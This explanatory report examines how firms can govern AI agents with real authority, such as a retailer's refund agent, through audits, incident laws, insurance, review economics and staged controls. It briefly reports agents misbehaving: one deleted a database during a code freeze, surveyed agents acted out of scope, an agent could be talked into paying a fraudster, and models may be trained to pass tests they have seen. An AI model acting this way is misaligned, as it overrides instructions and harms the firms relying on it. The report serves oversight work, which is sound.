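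US financial law offers further remedies. Since 2002, a listed company's audit committee, not its managers, has had to hire the outside auditor. The lead partner must rotate off after five years, and the auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. Rotation is hard to copy in AI auditing while few people can evaluate frontier models. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and questions about why they don't use established incident-response firms. Using those firms would give AI companies more auditors to choose from, but the company being audited would still be the auditor's client.

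An evaluator can also depend on a laboratory that pays it nothing. The laboratory can refuse access to its next model or ask to approve what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI, for example, asked to approve METR's summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agreement signed before the work begins should therefore guarantee access and the right to publish everything except details that would help attackers or expose private data. At the retailer, the finance controller or the board should appoint the auditor, and the board should receive the report before customer service can ask for changes.

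### Legal duties on frontier developers

Most new incident and audit measures apply to companies that develop the most powerful models.

| Measure | What it asks | Start | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incident practices | The ten practices above | 16 October 2026 | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | 29 September 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
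| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | 2 August 2025 | Yes |

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump called this self-policing agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Breaking it could still embarrass a signatory. The accord's external auditor would be a useful addition if the companies published the auditor's name and findings.

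New York's law applies only to large developers, who face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred so, like California's deadline, it can't shorten the time before anyone notices the incident. A company might also delay deciding that an event qualifies. The law would be harder to avoid if the 72 hours started when an employee first had good reason to suspect an incident.

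The Vanguard USA reports that a bill before the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Legal duties on firms that deploy agents

None of the measures in that table requires the retailer to report a bad refund. In the EU, firms that use high-risk systems will have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities, if they identify a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property. The provider will normally have 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Like the logging duties, these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and probably wouldn't cover a refund agent.

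Older laws already apply to AI systems. If the refund agent emails one customer's address and order history to another, the retailer may have to report a data breach, just as it would if a person had sent the email. A firm can also owe compensation for what its software tells people. Jake Moffatt bought a full-price Air Canada ticket because the airline's chatbot wrongly said he could claim a bereavement discount later. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning doesn't depend on any special law on AI.

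It is less clear how to get compensation when someone else's agent causes the harm. The Pulse of NH reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury, property damage or destroyed data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive doesn't cover a business's own losses, so a retailer would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

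A National Law Review article predicts that the voluntary US practices will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and will influence contracts and lawsuits. The practices could then extend to deployers without new legislation. The article also advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so they can keep some findings confidential. This protects the company in court but may make it slower to share lessons with other firms. The retailer's contract with its model supplier could address this in advance by requiring prompt notice of any incident that affects the agent, along with the relevant traces.

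### How insurance could put a price on authority

An insurer that covers an agent has to estimate what its authority could cost. For a loss that occurs λ times a year and costs L each time, the basic price is:

premium = λ × L × (1 + k)

Here k covers the insurer's expenses, profit and uncertainty. If the retailer loses its full daily limit of $30,000 once every two years, the expected loss is $15,000 a year, and with a k of 0.4 the premium is $21,000. If drills show that the retailer can stop the agent before it loses more than $5,000, the premium falls to $3,500. A better stop mechanism would save the retailer $17,500 a year in premiums, before any fault occurs.

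An insurer could quote a separate price for each delegation level. Moving the refund agent to Level 3 saves the retailer up to $120,000 a year in approvals, so the move still looks worthwhile if the extra cover costs $21,000. The insurer also has a reason not to underestimate the risk, because it would lose money by doing so. The retailer should bear a share of every loss, because a fully insured firm has less reason to maintain its controls.

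The rate λ is hard to estimate. Suppose an insurer has records covering six retailer-years without a major loss. By the rule of three, the yearly rate could still be as high as 0.5, so a cautious insurer would charge the full $21,000. With 60 clean years, the upper bound falls to 0.05 and the premium to $2,100. The agent may be equally safe in both cases, but the insurer charges more in the first because it has less data. Shared incident records would reduce this extra charge.

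More data won't solve the problem of simultaneous losses. If 1,000 insured retailers use the same model, one newly discovered trick could cost them $30,000 each on the same day, or $30 million in total. Even at the higher price, a year's premiums would total only $21 million. Insurers can spread the risk of house fires across many towns, but agents that share a model may all fail at once. An insurer therefore needs to know which model each customer uses, and may have to limit how many customers it covers on any one model.

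Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions then. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A retailer could therefore lose cover at its next renewal without having changed anything about the agent.

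Others sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs well below its initial standard. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A threshold of ten percentage points would be too coarse for a system that handles refunds, because a fall from 99.9% to 99% would multiply its errors by ten without triggering a payout.

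Definitions in insurance policies need as much attention as prices. National Law Review predicts that the US definition of a control incident will appear in insurance questionnaires. If an insurer covered only control incidents, the retailer's policy could pay out when the agent breaks a limit by itself but not when a fraudster talks the agent into paying. A cap on refunds doesn't limit every liability, because an agent can cause harm without moving any money, for example by wrongly accusing a customer of fraud or revealing an address.

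Insurers could also ease the conflict of interest created by auditors' fees. An insurer that appoints the auditor wants an accurate report, because it pays for losses from faults the auditor misses. Competition for customers can weaken that incentive, as it does for auditors. An insurer that excludes the largest losses also has little reason to look for their causes. The retailer would get the most useful check from an insurer that covers a substantial loss, sees the agent's traces and raises the premium when a drill goes badly.

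## Which investments each level needs, and in what order

A faster emergency stop or better logs could save the retailer money on insurance, but few firms can pay for everything at once. What to buy first depends partly on the agent's level. An agent that only gives advice needs few controls, while one that pays refunds on its own can lose thousands of dollars in an hour.

### What each level requires

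The requirements in the table accumulate, so an agent at Level 3 also needs everything listed for Levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Must exist before entry | Can follow later | Failure to expect without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory entry with a named owner | Full grant with limits | Nobody knows which agent to stop or whom to call | Guidance |
| 1 | Read-only access and a usage log | Credentials for single cases | The agent acts when it should only advise | Guidance |
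| 1 | Accuracy tests on the firm's own cases | Large audit samples | Staff follow wrong advice | Evidence |
| 2 | An identity of the agent's own | Identities that other firms can verify | Logs show the agent's work under a clerk's name | Guidance |
| 2 | An enforcement point that requires approval | Rules for unusual cases | The agent acts despite an instruction to wait | Evidence |
| 2 | Traces of the agent's original proposals | Tamper-evident storage | The raw success rate stays unknown | Reasoning |
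| 2 | Approvers with enough time, tested with planted cases | An automated reviewer | Approvals become routine clicks | Evidence |
| 3 | Caps on single payments and totals | Separate caps for each type of case | One fault repeats until someone notices | Reasoning |
| 3 | A stop, a rollback and a circuit breaker that staff have tested | Faster stops at night | Losses continue after the alarm | Guidance |
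| 3 | Enough audited decisions, and random audits that continue | Smaller audit samples | An unreliable agent gains authority | Reasoning |
| 4 | Monitoring that staff have tested with planted faults | Fewer routine reports | Errors that trigger no complaint go unnoticed | Reasoning |
| 4 | An outside test of the firm's own checks | Insurance priced by level | Nobody notices that the checks have stopped working | Reasoning |

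"Evidence" means that an experiment or a documented incident showed the failure. It doesn't mean the remedy has been proved to work. These entries are based on the automation-bias experiments, the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze, and the Claude Code testers who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. "Reasoning" covers conclusions that follow from arithmetic or from how the components work.

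The guidance comes mainly from Gartner and the World Economic Forum. Gartner recommends more controls as autonomy grows, from usage logs for an agent that only reads data to circuit breakers and rapid rollback for one that acts alone. The Forum says staff should test pausing the agent, revoking its access and reversing its work before the agent goes live. The table does not require a full test until Level 3 because approvers at Level 2 can stop payments by withholding approval. Neither organisation reports whether firms that follow its advice have fewer failures.

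### When human review pays

The retailer pays for approval again with every refund. Reviewing a decision is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

p × L × c > r

Here p is the agent's error rate, L is the loss from one error, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and r is the cost of a review. Dividing both sides by p × c gives the smallest loss worth reviewing:

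L > r ÷ (p × c)

Suppose that a careful review takes six minutes and costs $3, the agent makes serious errors in 1% of cases, and reviewers catch half of them:

$3 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $600

With these illustrative inputs, review saves more than it costs only on refunds above $600. If new evidence lowers the estimated error rate to 0.1%, that threshold rises to $6,000. The share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the error rate. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, the original threshold would rise from $600 to about $2,200.

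*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule that can also account for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the agent alone gets 0.1% of refunds wrong, but reviewers reject so many honest claims that 0.2% of decisions are wrong after review. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review makes the results worse and isn't worth paying for at any refund size.

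The rule also assumes that enough reviewers are available. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewers' capacity doesn't grow when agents produce more work. A retailer with too few reviewers should start with the refunds where review prevents the largest expected loss.

### Making review cheaper

Catching more errors usually costs more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checks find obvious errors, while deeper checks require increasingly expensive work such as recalculating a result or consulting an expert. Better tools can reduce these costs.

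*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check each piece of AI work. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, while a missed error takes ten hours to deal with later. Checking stops saving time when the error rate falls below about 0.85%, and showing that an agent is below that rate takes 352 audits that find no error.

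In Lijo's model, as long as the AI makes errors in more than 0.85% of its drafts, a well-informed worker checks less as the AI improves. About 0.85% of the finished work therefore contains a missed error, whether the AI makes errors in 10% of its drafts or 2%. In this range, a better AI saves time but doesn't improve quality, while making checking easier reduces the number of missed errors. At Level 2, the retailer might prevent more bad refunds by improving the approval screen than by paying for a better AI.

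This result assumes that the worker knows the agent's true error rate. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer had nine figures to check in each of a series of business briefs. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but the experiment is a reason to measure the raw success rate before relaxing review.

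Reviewers can also save time if they know which cases to skip. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of financial document work. When the tools didn't indicate their confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything and had to check 100% of the output. Requiring the tools to cite sources and state their confidence cut that share to 49% and kept remaining errors within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tools also check their own work cut the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and met the tolerance in 16 of 20 configurations.

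If the retailer achieved the reduction to 49%, it would avoid about 5,100 approvals a month and save $5,100. But a 1% tolerance allows ten times as many errors as the finance controller's target of 1 in 1,000. Many of Ahuja's test documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, and when the tools summarised long documents, their stated confidence was almost useless for predicting whether the summaries were right.

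The time needed to check each warning affects the savings too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food-assistance payments to compare ordinary review of risky categories with a combination of ordinary review and AI warnings. Where both methods met the error target, ordinary review alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combination if each warning took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much if each took ten minutes. No agency has yet confirmed these savings in practice.

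### Why the lowest limit sets the cap

The break-even line alone doesn't justify letting the agent pay $600 refunds. The retailer also has to limit its exposure and have evidence about refunds of that size. Suppose it will accept a $5,000 loss from one fault and can stop the agent within an hour. At 13.9 refunds an hour, that loss limit caps each refund at about $360. If auditors have sampled only refunds of up to $200, the retailer doesn't have the evidence to set the cap any higher than $200.

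| What limits the cap | With 1% errors | With 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: review doesn't pay below | $600 | $6,000 |
| Exposure: a one-hour fault costs at most $5,000 | $360 | $360 |
| Evidence: largest refund that auditors have sampled | $200 | $200 |
| Permitted cap | $200 | $200 |

The retailer has to use the lowest limit because each one guards against a different loss. Expensive review doesn't reduce the damage from a repeated fault. Being able to stop the agent quickly doesn't reduce errors that continue at a steady rate, and a good record on small refunds doesn't show that the agent can judge large ones.

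The table also helps the retailer decide what to buy next. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would move the cost line to $6,000 but would not raise the cap. Auditing refunds of up to $400 at Level 2 would raise the evidence limit, and exposure would then hold the cap at $360. A faster stop would help only after that audit. The authority ceiling of $250 would still apply until the controller issued a new grant.

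### The order of investment

Some components are of little use without others. Suppose the refund agent uses a clerk's login. The clerk handles 40% of the refunds and makes serious errors in 0.5% of them, while the agent handles the rest and makes serious errors in 1.5%. Auditors would find a combined error rate of 1.1% but could not tell which errors were the agent's. If the agent had its own login, they could use the logs to trace each error to the clerk or the agent.

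Identity has to come before useful logs, logs before audit samples, and samples before promotion. Auditors need logs of the agent's proposals to have a complete list from which to draw a random sample. Without that sample, the main argument for promotion is that few people have complained.

Many firms lack the earliest investments in this sequence. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders commissioned by Cequence Security, a vendor in this market. Only 54.5% said their organisations enforced a unique identity for every agent, and just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days.

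The retailer could instead start with tight caps and easy rollback. Suppose it lets the agent pay refunds of up to $20 each without approval, with a limit of $500 a day. Even if every payment were wrong for a week, the retailer would lose no more than $3,500. It can accept that loss without first proving that the agent is reliable. The World Economic Forum recommends starting with work of this kind, where errors are minor and reversible, and choosing projects that staff can deploy within weeks on existing systems.

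The only change this alternative makes to the order is that the retailer should buy caps and rollback early, because they protect it before it has any audit results. A separate identity still comes first, because the payment system must recognise the agent before it can apply the agent's caps. Caps also produce no evidence of how often the agent is wrong. If the retailer ran the $20 scheme for a year without traces, it would know how many customers had complained but not the agent's error rate, and nobody could recreate the missing records. Traces of short tasks cost so little to store that there is no good reason to delay them.

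The retailer's best order combines the two approaches:

1. Give the agent its own identity, set the caps in the payment system, and test how to stop it and cancel payments.
2. Keep a trace of every case from the first day.
3. Audit the agent's original decisions, including larger refunds that still need approval.
4. Use the results to improve the approval screen, and raise whichever limit currently holds the cap down.
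5. Add more sensitive monitoring and outside tests before moving to Level 4.

The volume of work determines how quickly this spending pays for itself. Moving all 10,000 refunds to Level 3 saves $10,000 a month in approvals, and auditing 5% of them costs $1,250. If the agent makes serious errors in 0.1% of cases and approvers used to catch half of those errors, the extra bad refunds cost $300. The retailer is left with $8,450 a month, so a $60,000 system pays for itself in about seven months. A retailer with a tenth of the refunds would need almost six years. Smaller firms therefore have a stronger reason to share one system among several agents or buy it from a supplier.

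Arun recommends measuring the total cost of each accepted result, including computing, review, rework and recovery from mistakes. A retailer that counted only the approvals it avoided would overestimate the savings from Level 3.

### Waiting for infrastructure or learning from small deployments

Some people argue that organisations should wait until the controls exist before giving AI systems authority. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, for example, argues that autonomy should grow only alongside visibility, limits, monitoring, reversibility and accountability. Others reply that small deployments produce the evidence firms need, and that waiting also has drawbacks.

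There is good evidence that passing a test is not enough. In Ahuja's study, 57 of 72 configurations produced a fully correct result in a single demonstration, but only 32 met the stricter standard for regular use. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that in the previous year an agent or AI feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that affected customers.

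Firms in VentureBeat's August survey were also more cautious than those in its July survey. Among those that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or were building towards it, fell from 75% to 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb notes that the two surveys used separate, self-selected groups, so the wider market may not have changed as much. The August survey had only 140 respondents.

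Delay can also be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 senior leaders, two-thirds of whom said compliance concerns were slowing the redesign of their workflows. On average, they expected adapting their most important processes to take four years. A retailer that could save $8,450 a month would miss out on about $400,000 in savings over that time. Delay also makes it more likely that staff will build agents in secret, a risk Gartner describes.

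But the average firm may lose less by waiting than the retailer would. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June:

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI agents, organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling AI agents, smaller organisations | about 22% | 22% |
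| Reporting any contribution from AI to operating profit | about 37% | 37% |

Large firms are expanding their use of agents, but the share of organisations that profit from AI hasn't grown. That share covers all uses of AI, so it doesn't measure the return on agents. Fixed costs could explain part of the gap between large and small organisations, but large ones also have more money and technical staff.

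Spending is rising much faster than the share of firms reporting a profit. Gartner (2026) forecasts that global spending on agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. Controls may not keep up. In a survey of 3,221 executives commissioned by IBM, three-quarters expected agents to be making some decisions on their own by 2027, but only 37% had designed their governance to grow with the number of agents (Market Business News, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*).

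About 6% of McKinsey's respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Tinkoff and colleagues found that these organisations were more likely than others to use agents widely and to work on preventing unauthorised actions. Good controls may have helped them expand, but successful companies may also have more to spend on both.

Gartner published no data with its forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, and the closest surveys can't confirm it because they measured different things. In the Cequence survey, organisations had ended or indefinitely paused 30% of their agent pilots, and security was a major factor in about half of those cases. In the Sinch survey, 74% of leaders reported withdrawing an AI agent from customer service. Both surveys came from companies that sell products in this market.

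Even if the forecast proves right, it won't settle the dispute, because some of those demotions would follow expensive incidents that earlier investment could have prevented. Others would be sensible responses to new evidence from small incidents that tight caps contained.

The main disagreement is about whether a firm can limit its losses before it knows how reliable an agent is. It can if the agent only issues $20 refunds, so waiting for a complete set of controls would waste time. But if the agent changes customers' bank details, one mistake could expose a customer's future payments, so the firm can't limit its losses in advance. A deployment overhang would give firms a stronger reason not to wait in both cases, but it wouldn't limit the losses.

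Shadow running and supervised work at Level 2 can both measure the agent's raw success rate without letting it pay anyone on its own. Supporters of early deployment sometimes overstate how much live authority they need to collect evidence. The retailer does need to grant live authority to learn how fraudsters behave once nobody approves refunds, but it may learn little about that with a $20 limit, because organised fraudsters might not bother with such small sums.

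### Investments that firms have to share

Some investments help every organisation that uses agents, but no single organisation gains enough to justify paying for them alone. Suppose a shared incident database costs $100,000 a year and reduces each retailer's expected major losses from $15,000 to $12,000. One retailer would gain only $3,000 from building it. A group of 72 would gain $216,000, and each member's share of the cost would be about $1,400. But every member would prefer the others to pay, and a firm that reports its own failure embarrasses itself while its competitors learn from it.

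| Investment | Why one firm won't fund enough | Who mainly pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident data | Other firms gain most from a report | Governments, nonprofits and the firms that investigate their own incidents |
| Identity standards | A standard is of little use until others adopt it | Taxpayers through NIST, and companies through membership fees and engineers' time |
| Independent test sets | Competitors can use a published test for nothing | Taxpayers through the UK's AI Security Institute, and donors through nonprofits such as METR |
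| Trained auditors | Staff can take their training to another employer | Audit firms, other employers and people who pay for their own courses |

Technology companies are working on identity standards because they want their products to work together. The World Economic Forum mentions two emerging schemes, the Agent Name Service and an identity extension to the Model Context Protocol, which would give lasting identities to agents that deal with other organisations. Companies may still favour standards that suit their own products, so publicly funded work at NIST is useful even where private money is available.

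Test sets need continuing support because developers who have seen a test can train their models to pass it. Someone has to keep writing new cases and keep some of them hidden. A group of retailers could contribute refund cases from past audits, with customers' details removed, and pay an independent body to run the tests. The results would soon lose their value if members could see the hidden cases.

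Governments could fund a confidential system for reporting near misses involving AI agents, similar to the one the US Federal Aviation Administration funds for pilots and other aviation workers. NASA runs the aviation system so that people don't have to report their mistakes directly to the regulator.

Insurers have a commercial reason to contribute as well. An insurer that covers 1,000 retailers benefits from incident data on all of them, and it could require them to report incidents as a condition of cover. Its customers then couldn't use the shared data without contributing to it. The insurer might prefer to keep the data from its competitors, so public funding for the database should be conditional on publishing anonymised results.
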